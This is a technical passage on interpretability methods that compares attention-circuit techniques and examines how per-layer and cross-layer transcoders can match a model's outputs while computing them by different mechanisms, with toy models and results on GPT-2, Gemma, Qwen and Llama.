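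In the graph for "The opposite of 'large' is", five key-query pairs, each in its own late head, carried 80 percent of the influence from the "large" features to "small". The original model needed more than 40 heads to carry the same share. The queries depended mainly on features for the quotation marks, and the keys on features for "opposite" and "large". Draye and colleagues see this as agreeing with the Claude 3.5 Haiku result. But in Haiku the "opposite" features acted on the query side, so the two models may compute where to attend in different ways. The prompts were also in different languages, one in English and one in French.

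A clear explanation of the sparse model may be wrong for the original. The training updated all of GPT-2's weights, including those of the MLP layers. Similar loss and benchmark results show only that the two models produce similar outputs. Their mechanisms clearly differ in some respects, since the number of heads fell from 61 to 9.

The sparse model may have kept the core of the original circuit and dropped redundant heads, which is how Draye and colleagues tend to interpret their results. It may also have moved the task to heads that played a minor role before. Testing whether the same nine heads matter most in the original model, and whether the same features direct them, could distinguish the two. Without such a test, the circuit describes only the sparse model. That is enough for someone who intends to use the sparse model itself, but the explanation can't be assumed to hold for a model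 already in use.

### What each method adds to a transcoder circuit

A per-layer transcoder circuit for induction starts with one edge, from "Sally" to the answer. The three methods extend it in different ways.

| Method | What it adds | New approximation |
|---|---|---|
| QK attribution with head loadings | The heads that carried the edge, and the feature pairs behind their scores | Explains scores rather than attention weights; errors enter from both tokens; in the published version, edges through MLP layers are no longer linear |
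| Lorsa | Attention units as nodes, each writing in one direction, with feature pairs for their scores | Attends with its own learned patterns; groups of heads share query and key weights |
| Sparse post-training | Few enough heads and token pairs to examine one by one | The circuit describes a retrained model |

QK attribution stays closest to the original model because it keeps the model's own heads and attention patterns. One could also use it with transcoders. In the local replacement model, the state at each token is a sum of the embedding, transcoder features, error nodes and information that the frozen heads have moved from earlier tokens. Multiplying out the sums for two tokens gives the attention score between them in terms of nodes already in the graph. For induction, the largest term should pair the second "Aunt" with information about the first "Aunt" that a previous-token head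 has moved to "Sally".

This would still require finding the heads that matter. The removal scores that Draye and colleagues used also work for a model with ordinary attention, but computing them took several hours per graph even for GPT-2, and larger models have far more heads and take longer prompts.

Lorsa and sparse post-training shorten the circuit, but their explanations still need testing in the original model, which can be done with an intervention like the one on Aunt Sally. To test the "you" unit in Pythia-160M, one could remove the "previous token is thank" features from the keys of the two original heads in layer 5, while leaving what they copy unchanged. If the unit describes these heads correctly, they should attend less from a second "thank" to the earlier "you", and the model should become less likely to repeat "you", unless other heads compensate.

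## How a transcoder can match an absolute-value network by another mechanism

Even when the attention patterns have been explained, the rest of the circuit still runs through transcoder features. A transcoder can reproduce an MLP layer's outputs almost perfectly while computing them differently. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) demonstrates this with an example small enough to check by hand.

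Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, traces the problem to 2024, when researchers began to use transcoders instead of sparse autoencoders for circuit analysis. An autoencoder describes what a layer's activations contain. If its features are monosemantic and reconstruct the activations well, the description is valid, even if it makes the model's next step hard to follow. A transcoder describes how the layer gets from its input to its output. Different mechanisms can produce the same output, just as two sorting programs can return the same list after different steps. Olah admits he underestimated at the time how much the switch to transcoders changed.

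Dunefsky and colleagues compared transcoders with autoencoders on "faithfulness", meaning how closely the outputs match. Mechanistic faithfulness is stricter because it also covers responses to changed inputs, but it doesn't require identical weights. For example, doubling a ReLU unit's input weights and bias and halving its output weights doesn't change the unit's contribution to the output.

### A layer that computes absolute values

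The layer in Olah's example takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each. It uses two ReLU units per number:

    y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

For an input of 0.7, the first unit outputs 0.7 and the second outputs 0. For an input of −0.7, the first outputs 0 and the second outputs 0.7. Because the layer's mechanism is known exactly, one can check whether a transcoder reproduces it.

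In the training data, each x_i is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. On such data, Olah's transcoders learned almost exactly the same units as the layer. He then replaced some of the inputs, 5 percent in the main example, with copies of a single point:

    p = [1, 1, 1, 0, 0, ...]

The layer treats p like any other input, and three of its units fire, one for each of the first three coordinates. But the transcoder now learned an extra feature that fires on p and writes p. Olah calls this a datapoint feature. A simple version is

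    p · ReLU(x1 + x2 + x3 − 2)

At p the sum is 3, so the activation is 1 and the output is exactly right. This uses one active feature, while the true solution uses three.

The sparsity penalty therefore favours the datapoint feature. Olah used a penalty based on the tanh function, which levels off as activations grow, so the penalty approximates the number of active features. If each active feature adds λ to the penalty, the datapoint feature reduces the total by about 2λ whenever p occurs. Since p makes up 5 percent of the data, the average reduction is 0.1λ per input. Doubling either λ or the number of repeats doubles this reduction, which would explain Olah's finding that their product determines whether datapoint features form.

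The output error does little to prevent them. On ordinary inputs, the feature fires only if the first three coordinates add up to more than 2. If each coordinate is nonzero one time in ten, this happens about once in 48,000 inputs, so the training data rarely show how the feature behaves except at p.

The transcoder also needs to stop its units for the first three coordinates from firing at p, since the output would otherwise be twice as large as it should be. Olah found that it keeps these units but rotates their encoder vectors so that they stay silent there. For example, the unit for the first coordinate could become

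    ReLU(x1 − 0.6·x2 − 0.6·x3)

The rotated unit still gives 1 at [1, 0, 0], but its input at p is −0.2. It now also wrongly fires when x1 is zero and x2 is negative. A datapoint feature therefore improves the transcoder only if p is common enough to outweigh these errors.

### What the circuit at p would look like

Suppose three earlier features, A, B and C, supply the first three coordinates, each with a value of 1. In the original layer, A alone produces the first output, B alone the second and C alone the third.

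In an attribution graph for p, all three inputs feed into the datapoint feature, which writes all three outputs. A reader would conclude that the model recognises the combination, perhaps as a memorised phrase. Nothing in the graph would reveal the mistake, because the transcoder's error at p is zero. There is therefore no error node, and this step doesn't lower the replacement or completeness scores.

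Removing C shows that the graph is wrong. The original layer still outputs [1, 1, 0]. In the transcoder, the datapoint feature's sum drops to 2 and its activation to zero. The two rotated units for the first two coordinates now fire at 0.4 each, so the transcoder outputs [0.4, 0.4, 0]. These units don't appear in the graph for p because they were inactive on p.

The usual intervention, subtracting the feature's contribution from the real MLP layer's output, would not reveal the mistake. At p this subtracts [1, 1, 1], and all three outputs become zero, as the graph predicts. As with MLP 10 in the greater-than task, changing the layer's input would be more informative.

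The same test is useful when a datapoint feature might be correct. Language models very likely memorise some texts, and a faithful transcoder should then have features for them, so a feature that fires on only one phrase is not evidence of a fault. If the original MLP layer also loses the whole output when one word of the phrase changes, the feature describes the layer well.

### Matching the Jacobian as well as the output

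The Jacobian collects such responses for very small changes. The entry in row i and column j shows how much output i changes when input j increases slightly. At p, the Jacobians on the first three coordinates are:

    original layer        transcoder
    1  0  0               1  1  1
    0  1  0               1  1  1
    0  0  1               1  1  1

Each output of the layer depends only on the corresponding input, whereas each output of the transcoder depends on all three inputs. Treated as lists of nine numbers, the two matrices have a cosine similarity of 3 / (√3 × 3) ≈ 0.58, even though the layer and the transcoder produce identical outputs at p.

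Olah proposes to penalise this difference during training, which he calls Jacobian matching. The additional term in the loss is the sum of the squared differences between all the entries:

    ‖J_MLP(x) − J_TC(x)‖²

For the datapoint feature at p it equals 6, one for each wrong entry, while the ordinary output error is 0.

For a ReLU layer, the Jacobian is a sum with one term per active unit, formed from that unit's input and output weights. Reordering the units, or doubling a unit's input weights and halving its output weights, leaves the Jacobian unchanged, so it is unaffected by differences in the weights that don't matter. A ReLU network is linear between the points where its units switch on or off. If the transcoder and the layer have the same output and Jacobian at p, they therefore agree on the inputs around p, up to the nearest point where a unit in either one switches.

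Computing full Jacobians would take an enormous amount of computation. For one MLP layer of GPT-2 small, a Jacobian has 768 × 768 ≈ 590,000 entries and differs for every token. Olah therefore multiplies both Jacobians by a random vector v and compares only the products, which backpropagation can compute efficiently. On average, the squared length of the difference between the products is proportional to the full penalty.

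The example is small enough to confirm this. The difference between the two matrices has zeros on the diagonal and a 1 (ignoring signs) everywhere else. Multiplying it by v = [1, 1, 1] gives [2, 2, 2], whose squared length is 12. Multiplying it by v = [1, 1, −1] gives [0, 0, 2], whose squared length is 4. Of the eight vectors with entries of 1 or −1, two give 12 and six give 4, so the average is 6.

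Jacobian matching removed the datapoint feature from Olah's toy transcoder, but the features for the first three coordinates remained slightly rotated, so the transcoder did not fully return to the original solution.

Olah also used a rough memorisation score, which compares the component of a feature's output at p in the direction of p with that output's largest single coordinate. The score is √3 − 1 ≈ 0.73 for the datapoint feature and zero for a feature that writes to only one coordinate. Olah describes the improvement in the total score as dramatic. But calculating the score requires knowing which point the transcoder may have memorised, and nobody has a list of such points for a real transcoder's training text.

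### How a transcoder could cheat

Training could also satisfy the new penalty without removing the datapoint feature. Olah compares this to gradient masking, a problem in research on adversarial attacks, where training alters a network's gradients without making the network more robust. Features that are barely active but have large derivatives could similarly alter a transcoder's gradients.

We can add a feature that fires at ReLU(x1 − 0.999) and writes −1 to the second and third outputs, and do the same for x2 and x3. At p each of these features has an activation of only 0.001, so the output barely changes. But each adds two entries of −1 to the Jacobian, and together they cancel all six wrong entries, so the Jacobian at p is now the identity, as it should be. However, each correcting feature switches off once its input falls to 0.999. If x3 falls to 0.9, for example, the transcoder gives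 about [0.9, 0.9, 0.9] instead of [1, 1, 0.9].

Whether the trick has a lower sparsity penalty than the true solution depends on how training measures sparsity. If the penalty is the sum of each activation times the length of its feature's decoder vector, the true solution's penalty at p is 3. The trick's penalty is √3 ≈ 1.73 for the datapoint feature, plus about 0.004 for the three corrections. If the penalty is the number of active features, the trick's penalty is higher, because it needs four features and the true solution needs three.

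Olah reports that the tanh penalty helps significantly because it is closer to a count of active features, but unless it is very steep, it will penalize an activation of 0.001 only slightly. He suggests also penalizing each feature's contribution to the Jacobian, measured as the length of its encoder vector times the length of its decoder vector. In this example, that penalty would be 3 for the true solution and about 7.2 for the trick.

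### Why a perfect match may be undesirable

Because of superposition, Olah doubts that a transcoder for a language model becomes more faithful the more closely it matches the layer's Jacobian. Suppose a concept is spread over ten neurons, each of which also helps represent other concepts. When the concept is active, all ten neurons respond to changes in the input, including changes that concern the other concepts. Olah expects the Jacobian to have one large component for the active concept and nine small ones for the rest. He regards the small ones as an artifact that a transcoder need not reproduce.

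This makes the similarity hard to interpret. Suppose the large component has a size of 1 and the nine small ones 0.2 each. A transcoder that captures the large component perfectly and ignores the others has a cosine similarity of 1/√1.36 ≈ 0.86 with the layer. If the small components have a size of 0.5 each, the similarity falls to 1/√3.25 ≈ 0.55, which is lower than the datapoint feature's 0.58, even though only this transcoder has the right mechanism. A low score is therefore a reason to investigate, but doesn't prove that a transcoder is unfaithful.

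Sparse transcoders can't match the whole Jacobian, because each active feature adds only one direction in which the output can respond. With 50 active features, the output can respond in at most 50 directions, while the residual stream of GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions.

### One layer at a time

Olah partly answers his own concern by pointing out that a per-layer transcoder has to predict the model's true state after every MLP layer, using a single nonlinearity each time. This greatly limits how far its mechanism can diverge from the model's. Similarly, if one sorting program had to match another's memory after every step, the two would probably have to be the same program.

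This is a good argument about the order of a computation. If a model first computes that Dallas is in Texas and only in a later layer that the capital is Austin, an accurate per-layer transcoder has to write the information about Texas at the layer where the model does. Cross-layer transcoders are less constrained. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses a Boolean toy model to show that they can turn a multi-step circuit into a sum of single steps.

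The argument doesn't help with the absolute-value example, which has only one step. The transcoder produces exactly the right state at p and still has the wrong mechanism. The comparison with sorting also makes the argument look stronger than it is. One step of a sorting program might swap two entries, whereas an MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, whose computation a transcoder can divide up in many ways.

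These differences can grow over several layers even when the transcoders match the state at every layer at p. If we replace three absolute-value layers in a row, without a residual stream, with copies of the transcoder that has the datapoint feature, all three copies are exact at p. When x3 drops to 0.9, the original layers pass [1, 1, 0.9] along unchanged, but the first transcoder gives 0.9 for each of the three coordinates. These add up to 2.7, so the second gives 0.7 for each. Those add up to 2.1, so the third gives 0.1 for each.

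Perturbation tests on Anthropic's 18-layer model showed the same tendency. The discrepancies grew over later layers, although such growth can have other causes. Accurate states at every layer thus support claims about what information is present in the model at each layer. They give much weaker support to the edges, which are claims about which inputs produced which outputs.

### Evidence from real models

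Olah asks readers to treat his note like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting, and to have low confidence in all its claims. The example proves that a transcoder can have the wrong mechanism despite a very small error, but it doesn't show how often this happens in language models. Both conditions he identified are present in language models, since their training texts contain many repeated passages and their transcoders are trained for sparsity.

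About two weeks before the note appeared, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues reported Jacobian measurements on the 18-layer model in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*. They compared transcoders with a new replacement for the MLP layer, whose units, called transforms, each multiply the layer's input by a matrix when active. At the same L0, the new replacement's Jacobians were substantially more similar to the MLP layer's than the transcoders' were. The transcoders also seemed to become less faithful as they grew larger.

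The absolute-value example suggests why transforms might do better than transcoder features. A single active transform that copies the first three coordinates to the output, with a constant strength of 1 around p, gives both the right output and the right Jacobian. Each transcoder feature writes in only one direction, so a transcoder cannot be both sparse and right about the Jacobian here. But a transform has no fixed output direction, which makes attribution graphs more unwieldy, and Lindsey and colleagues could not clearly interpret all of the transforms they found.

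They also give the lookup features for addition, such as the "6 + 9" feature, as a possible example of a different mechanism in a real model. Other research suggests that transformers arrange numbers geometrically and add them with simple transformations. If so, a graph of lookup features can predict the right sums but misses the structure that produces them. Olah distinguishes unfaithful descriptions from ones that are true but needlessly complicated, and notes that many concerns about transcoders involve both. The addition features may have both problems.

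*Sparse Transformer (2026)* tests transcoders in a setting where the correct features are known. The transcoders' output vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones, compared with 0.465 for the decoder vectors of sparse autoencoders. The paper attributes this advantage to the transcoder's task, because having to reproduce the layer's behaviour rules out some convenient but unfaithful features. This is evidence that predicting a layer's output constrains the mechanism to some extent. But low error did not guarantee the right features, even in this controlled setting. The transcoders had a normalised error of only 0.01, yet a similarity of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees between their output vectors and the true ones.

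No published work seems to have tested Jacobian matching on a real language model. The closest attempts use Jacobians for other purposes or improve the match indirectly. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* describes a training method that makes most entries of the Jacobian between input and output features zero in several GPT-2-style networks. Training with Jacobians is therefore feasible at that scale, but a sparse Jacobian is easier to read without necessarily being closer to the model's own. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured a similarity of about 0.3 between the Jacobians of transcoders and MLP layers on Gemma 3 4B. Pulling each feature towards a few neurons during training raised that similarity.

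Some researchers instead check whether an intervention has the same effect in the replacement model and the original. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing (2026)* trains transcoders to imitate how fine-tuning changed the MLP layers of a reasoning model. About 5,600 of the transcoders' features account for hesitation words such as "wait". Removing these features from the transcoders shortened responses by more than half, and suppressing them in the reasoning model also shortened its responses. This is good evidence that the features' outputs affect hesitation, but not that the model's own MLP layers compute those outputs from the same inputs.

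## Two explanations of how Gemma 2 2B completes the MIT licence

Nobody knows the true mechanism of a trained language model, so researchers can't check a transcoder's account of it the way Olah checked his absolute-value network. But they can apply two kinds of transcoder to the same model and compare the circuits. If the circuits imply different mechanisms for the same prediction, at least one is misleading.

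Georg Lange, Rick Goldstein and colleagues found such a case in Google's Gemma 2 2B. They described it in a forum post and then in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Their example is the MIT licence, a short text that accompanies much open-source software. After the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma predicts "sell" with nearly 100 percent probability.

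### General grammar or a lookup

In the circuit from per-layer transcoders, two groups of late-layer features are active on the word "or". One group promotes every form of "sell", including "sold", "selling" and "sale". The other fires on lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs, including "edit", "build", "install" and "sell".

"Sell" is the only word that both groups promote. Suppose each group adds 4 to the score of every word it promotes, so "sell" scores 8 and five other words score 4. If we ignore all other words, the softmax gives "sell" a probability of e⁸ / (e⁸ + 5e⁴) ≈ 92 percent.

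The verb features receive input directly from the embeddings of the verbs in the list, and from features for software and legal contexts. The features for forms of "sell" depend on features for "and/or" and for software-licence contexts. They also receive some input directly from tokens specific to the MIT licence, which may reflect memorisation. The circuit suggests that the model's general grammar stays active and a few memorised associations adjust the result.

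The circuit from a cross-layer transcoder also has a feature that promotes forms of "sell" and another that fires on exactly the commas in the licence's list of verbs. But both receive most of their input directly from features in layers 0 and 1, which either represent single tokens or fire regardless of context. The researchers looked for a counterpart to the general verb features and found none. This circuit suggests that the model has memorised the passage and looks up the next word from the tokens before it.

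### Testing the verb features

To test whether the verb features are general, the researchers had a language model write 20 prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and 20 control prompts. The features fired at the expected positions in 11 of the 20 verb-list prompts and in none of the controls.

They also steered two of these features, one in layer 22 and one in layer 25, with a strength of −0.7. The model then predicted "selling" instead of "sell". The researchers repeated the experiment on a licence they had invented, which also listed present-tense verbs. The same features were active, and steering them again moved the predictions towards participles, such as "publishing" and "printing".

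These intermediate verb features also fire outside the MIT licence, so a licence-specific feature can't fully replace them. If they fired only on that licence, a cross-layer transcoder might reasonably merge them with an earlier feature for it. The features read the original model's residual stream, so their activity also shows that the stream distinguishes at least some verb lists from other text. But they missed 9 of the 20 lists, so "lists of present-tense verbs" is too broad a label.

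The steering result is weaker evidence about the mechanism. Layer 25 is the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, and only three layers follow layer 22, so much of the change could come directly from the decoder vectors, as with MLP 10 in the greater-than task.

Changing the verbs in the licence to their "-ing" forms would test the two explanations more directly. Given "publishing, distributing, sublicensing, and/or", a model that relies on general verb features should tend to predict "selling", whereas a model that has only memorised the original passage has no stored continuation for the altered text.

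### A circuit that loses its second step

To explain why the transcoders disagree, the researchers built a small model whose mechanism they knew completely. They set its weights by hand to compute

    (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

Each input is +1 for true or −1 for false, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The model has two MLP layers, a residual stream and no attention. Its first layer has four neurons:

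    e = ReLU(a − b − 1)      f = ReLU(b − a − 1)
    g = ReLU(c − d − 1)      h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a is 1 and b is −1, e is 1 and f is 0. If a and b are equal, both neurons are 0. The second layer has a single neuron that combines the results:

    i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

The neuron computes 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 when both XORs are true and 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 when only one is. Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream, so there is no superposition to complicate the result.

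The researchers trained both kinds of transcoder on all 16 possible inputs, and both reproduced the outputs of the two layers perfectly. The second layer of the per-layer transcoder recovered the second step by learning to read only e, f, g and h and to fire only when the whole expression was true.

In the cross-layer transcoder, no second-layer feature ever fired. Eight features in the first layer produced the outputs of both layers. Four of them each recognised one of the four input combinations that make the expression true. The other four each detected that one of the XORs was false. A simplified version of one of the first four is

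    ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3)

This gives 1 when a and c are 1 and b and d are −1, and 0 for the other 15 inputs. Three similar features with different signs cover the remaining true combinations, so the transcoder has replaced a two-step calculation with a lookup table.

If we block e and g before they reach the second layer, i falls from 1 to 0 in the original model, but it would stay at 1 in the cross-layer transcoder, because the lookup feature reads only the four inputs. The transcoder is therefore mechanistically unfaithful, even though it has no reconstruction error on any of the 16 input combinations.

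However, the design of the per-layer transcoder did not guarantee the right answer. The residual stream still contains a, b, c and d at the second layer, so the transcoder could have used the same four lookup features there. For every true combination, one feature would have been active, just as in the solution it found.

### Why extra decoders cost little

A cross-layer transcoder needs active features in its first layer to reproduce that layer's output. These features can also write to later layers without increasing the number of active features. If training limits only this number, as it does with an activation function that keeps the k largest values, it doesn't penalize the additional decoders that write to later layers.

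The penalty that Ameisen and colleagues used does take the size of the decoders into account, but it joins all the decoder vectors of a feature into one long vector and measures its length. For a feature with activation z, the penalty is

    λ · tanh(c · ‖[d_1, d_2, ..., d_N]‖ · z)

where c is a constant and d_1 to d_N are the decoder vectors for N layers. If each has a length of 1, the joined vector has a length of √N. Writing to nine layers therefore gives a length of 3, while nine separate features with one decoder each have a total length of 9.

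The tanh makes the difference larger because it never exceeds 1. If λ, c and z are all 1, the penalty is tanh(3) ≈ 0.995 for the feature that writes to nine layers and 9 × tanh(1) ≈ 6.9 for the nine separate features. The lower penalty is useful when a feature persists over nine layers, but it applies equally when the later layers compute something new.

The toy model only partly supports this explanation. When the expression is true, the original model uses three active neurons and the lookup table uses one feature. But averaged over all 16 inputs, the original model has 1.25 active neurons and the cross-layer transcoder has about 2 active features. The transcoder probably needed features for false inputs too because the researchers had standardised the layer outputs, so an inactive neuron no longer corresponded to a target of zero. The experiment shows that training can produce the shortcut,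 but it is less clear that the shortcut was the sparser solution here.

The researchers acknowledge that lookup tables also become impractical as the number of combinations grows. With ten XOR pairs instead of two, the original design would need 21 neurons, but a lookup table would need 2¹⁰ = 1,024 features for the true combinations alone. For a memorised passage, however, the transcoder has to detect only one combination, so a shortcut for the licence would probably need few features.

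### Evidence from GPT-2, Gemma and Qwen

If cross-layer transcoders move computation into early features, their early layers should have more active features than their later ones. The researchers trained both kinds of transcoder on GPT-2 small with 100 million tokens of web text, aiming for about 12 to 15 active features per layer. To keep the comparison fair, they trained the per-layer transcoders jointly, with a loss summed over all layers. Layer 0 of the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer.

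They then measured how much each layer contributed to the most likely next token in Gemma 2 2B. For each attribution graph, they added up the positive edges from features in layers 0 to n and divided the sum by the total for all layers. With per-layer transcoders, this share grew roughly in proportion to n. With a cross-layer transcoder, nearly all of the total came from layers 0 and 1. The text describes 60 prompts, split equally among memorised passages, hand-written prompts and random internet sentences, but the figure caption gives 45.

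Neither result shows that the transcoder skipped a step. If the model represents a concept in the same way from layer 0 to layer 9, per-layer transcoders may use ten active features for it, while a cross-layer transcoder needs only one, in layer 0. L0 would then be higher in the early layers even if the circuit were entirely accurate.

The attribution result has the same problem, because an edge from a cross-layer feature sums what the feature writes at every layer before its target. Part of the contribution credited to layer 0 may therefore enter the residual stream much later. The two sets of Gemma transcoders also came from different projects, and other differences in training may have affected the comparison.

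The pattern is less extreme in a larger model. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained cross-layer transcoders on Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers. They allowed 360 active features per token and let the training distribute them over the layers. Layer 3 received 13.8 on average and the last layer 0.90, although the early layers are relatively easy to reconstruct. Zhuo and colleagues explain this as Lange's team does: early features can write to later layers with little loss of sparsity.

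But layer 16, in the part of the model that is hardest to reconstruct, received the most features, 14.36. From layer 5 to layer 27, the number of features a layer received correlated strongly (0.85) with that layer's error in a cross-layer transcoder that gave every layer the same number. A version with a different activation function also gave layer 16 the most features. So the concentration in layer 0 that Lange's team found in GPT-2 small is not a general property of cross-layer transcoders.

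### Features that several layers build together

Researchers developed cross-layer transcoders because per-layer ones have the opposite weakness. As the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes, each per-layer dictionary can learn its own copy of a feature that persists across layers, which leads to chains like the seven Copenhagen steps.

Such a chain is tedious to read, and it can also break. Ameisen and colleagues point out that if one layer's transcoder lacks the repeated feature, a researcher may be unable to trace the path back any further. If each of seven transcoders independently had a 90 percent chance of containing its copy, the whole chain would be present only 0.9⁷ ≈ 48 percent of the time. A single cross-layer feature avoids this risk.

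Lindsey and colleagues compared cross-layer and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. The cross-layer ones generally had higher replacement scores at the same sparsity, even when both kinds had about the same number of parameters, though the per-layer ones were not dramatically worse. However, the replacement score favours short paths, so a cross-layer transcoder can score higher by skipping a step that the model actually performs.

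It is not known what the cross-layer connections correspond to in the original model. Lindsey and colleagues mention one hypothesis, that part of each MLP layer's behaviour is linear and the connections capture how this part passes on earlier features. If so, giving a per-layer transcoder an extra linear connection from its input to its output should bring much of the same benefit. On GPT-2, adding this connection reduced reconstruction error but did not significantly improve the replacement score.

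Lange, Goldstein and colleagues distinguish two things successive layers might be doing. In cross-layer superposition, the layers act like one large MLP layer, each adding to the same feature without depending on the others' results. In a multi-step circuit, a later layer transforms an intermediate result into something else. The researchers take it as evidence of a multi-step circuit if the intermediate result and the final feature have largely orthogonal directions.

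The proposed test to distinguish the two explanations is to cut the connection between the layers. Removing a neuron wouldn't distinguish them, because it may degrade the output under either one. Suppose three layers each add 1 to a feature based on the original input. The total is 3 even if no layer receives the others' output. In the Boolean model, by contrast, cutting the connection reduces the output from 1 to 0.

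Some chains may fall in between. If one layer writes 1, the next reads it and adds 1, and a third reads the total of 2 and adds 2, the final total is 4. Without the connections between layers, only the first 1 would remain. All three layers write the same feature, so a single cross-layer feature describes the result well but hides the amplification that produced most of it. The mutually reinforcing Copenhagen and Denmark features may work like this. Both a short circuit and a long one would omit or obscure something a reader might want to know.

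### Objections and possible remedies

Readers of the forum post questioned whether a wrong mechanism matters if the outputs are right. One argued that unfaithfulness matters only when it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested testing the Boolean model with values other than 1 and −1. Lange agreed that a faithful replacement should behave similarly on new data, but said this isn't enough. For example, two models can multiply any pair of numbers correctly by different methods.

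The Boolean model shows how weak the suggested test could be. The sum of the four simplified lookup features equals i on every input with values between −1 and 1, including the 16 training inputs. The original model and the lookup table differ only outside that range. For example, when a is 1.5, b is −1.5 and the other two inputs are 0, the original model gives 1 and the lookup table gives 0. Blocking the connection between the layers shows that the lookup mechanism is wrong without requiring such unusual inputs.

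Another reader thought this cross-layer transcoder might simply have missed one feature in the licence example. Lange replied that missing features in the middle layers are the problem, and that the sparsity loss encourages the transcoder to omit them. But one example isn't enough to tell how often this happens, and every transcoder lacks some of the model's features for reasons unrelated to cross-layer decoders. Lange also said that cross-layer transcoders fail on memorised sequences, although these should be the simplest, and that the team could not yet explain why. The licence is a memorised sequence, so its circuit may be a poor guide to how the model handles other text.

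The per-layer circuit may also be the wrong one. The researchers concede that Gemma may complete the licence by a shallow lookup, in which case the intermediate structure is an artefact of the per-layer transcoders. The verb features are hard to dismiss altogether, because tests show that they respond to other texts and that steering them has sensible effects. But the model could have such features and still rely mainly on memorised associations for this passage.

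The researchers think the most promising way to discourage shortcuts is to penalise the length of each decoder vector separately. Writing to nine layers would then count as 9 instead of 3. They had not trained transcoders this way, but a reader who had tried something similar on Qwen 3 saw little change in how L0 varied between layers. The tanh may be one reason. If it is still applied to the sum of the lengths, the penalty for one feature can't exceed λ, however many layers the feature writes to. In the example above, the feature's penalty would rise only from 0.995 to almost exactly 1, still far below the 6.9 for nine separate features.

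They also suggest letting each feature write only to nearby layers. In an 80-layer model, a limit of five layers would reduce the number of decoder matrices from 3,240 to 390, so training would take much less compute. The limit would also rule out a jump from layer 0 to layer 25, but not shortcuts within five layers. A feature that really persists across the whole model would again need several copies.

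Other proposals would penalise large differences in L0 between layers, or reward features whose activations correlate with those of neurons at the same layer. Equalising L0 could produce spurious features for layers that do little. Rewarding correlation with neurons makes more direct use of the original mechanism, and Shabalin and Piotrowski find that many features in per-layer transcoders already resemble single neurons. But if a concept is spread over many neurons, its feature may correlate only weakly with each of them, so this reward could favour features that are easy to match over those that matter to the computation.

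## How much of a transcoder matches the MLP of Gemma 3 4B

Nobody knows how Gemma completes the MIT licence, but its neuron weights are public, so anyone can compare them with a transcoder's features. Shabalin and Piotrowski did this for 13 open transcoders (11 per-layer and 2 cross-layer) trained on Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. Most of their detailed tests use Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, a residual stream of 2,560 dimensions and 10,240 neurons in each MLP layer.

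They found that some transcoder features, which they call neuron features, are close copies of single neurons. In most of their tests, the remaining features were much less closely related to the original layer.

### The two directions of a gated neuron

A neuron in GPT-2 reads its input along one direction. The neurons in these newer models are gated, which means that they read along two directions and multiply the results:

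    g = w_gate · x        u = w_up · x
    a = σ(g) · u

The function σ is a smooth version of ReLU, close to zero for very negative g and close to g for large positive g. The neuron adds its output vector w_down, scaled by a, to the layer's output.

When a neuron is strongly active, g is usually positive, u is about equally often positive or negative, and a is roughly g · u. If g and u are both 3, a is about 9 and grows fastest when x moves in the direction w_gate + w_up. If g is 3 and u is −3, a is about −9, and its size grows fastest in the direction w_gate − w_up. One gated neuron therefore behaves like two features:

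    positive half:   encoder w_gate + w_up,   decoder  w_down
    negative half:   encoder w_gate − w_up,   decoder −w_down

This holds only approximately, when g and u are similar in size. In a sample of 300 neurons from three layers, the average direction at high activations roughly matched the predicted one. After the split, each layer of Gemma 3 4B has 20,480 half-neurons.

A transcoder feature counts as a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder both have a cosine similarity of more than 0.6 or 0.7 (depending on the test) with the same half-neuron. Chance can't produce such a match, because two random directions in 2,560 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, and even the closest match among 20,480 random directions would stay below 0.1. But a similarity of 0.7 is an angle of about 45 degrees, so half of the feature's squared length may lie outside the half-neuron's direction.

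Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore checked whether a neuron's activation predicts when the matching feature fires. They used AUC, the probability that the neuron is more active on a token where the feature fires than on one where it doesn't (0.5 is chance). Among pairs with closely matching decoders, the median AUC was about 0.98 when the encoder similarity was between 0.7 and 0.85, but only about 0.66 when it was between 0.5 and 0.7. The second figure comes from just 15 pairs, but it suggests that some features that pass the looser threshold of 0.6 fire on different tokens from their neurons.

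Even a good match between a feature and a neuron is only approximate. In layer 22, the median neuron feature fired about a third as often as its neuron, in a subset of the contexts where the neuron fired.

### Common in late layers, rarer in early ones

The table gives the share of neuron features in six of the transcoders, at the threshold of 0.7. "Dictionary" means all of a transcoder's features, and "active" means those that fire on a token.

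| Transcoder | Dictionary, first half of layers | Dictionary, second half | Active, first half | Active, second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B (L0 about 47) | 2.6% | 7.2% | 22% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.9% | 17.7% | 22% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 3.8% | 3.8% | 26% | 14% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 5.6% | 7.9% | 42% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% | 31.1% | 24% | 34% |
| Gemma 2 2B (cross-layer) | 23.9% | 21.7% | 43% | 35% |

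In seven of the 13 transcoders, neuron features made up more than half of the active features in the second half of the layers. This share varied more in the early layers, where it was already 42 percent in Qwen 3 8B. Two thirds of the way through the model, neuron features' share of activations at the looser threshold rose from 58 percent in Gemma 3 1B to 83 percent in Gemma 3 27B.

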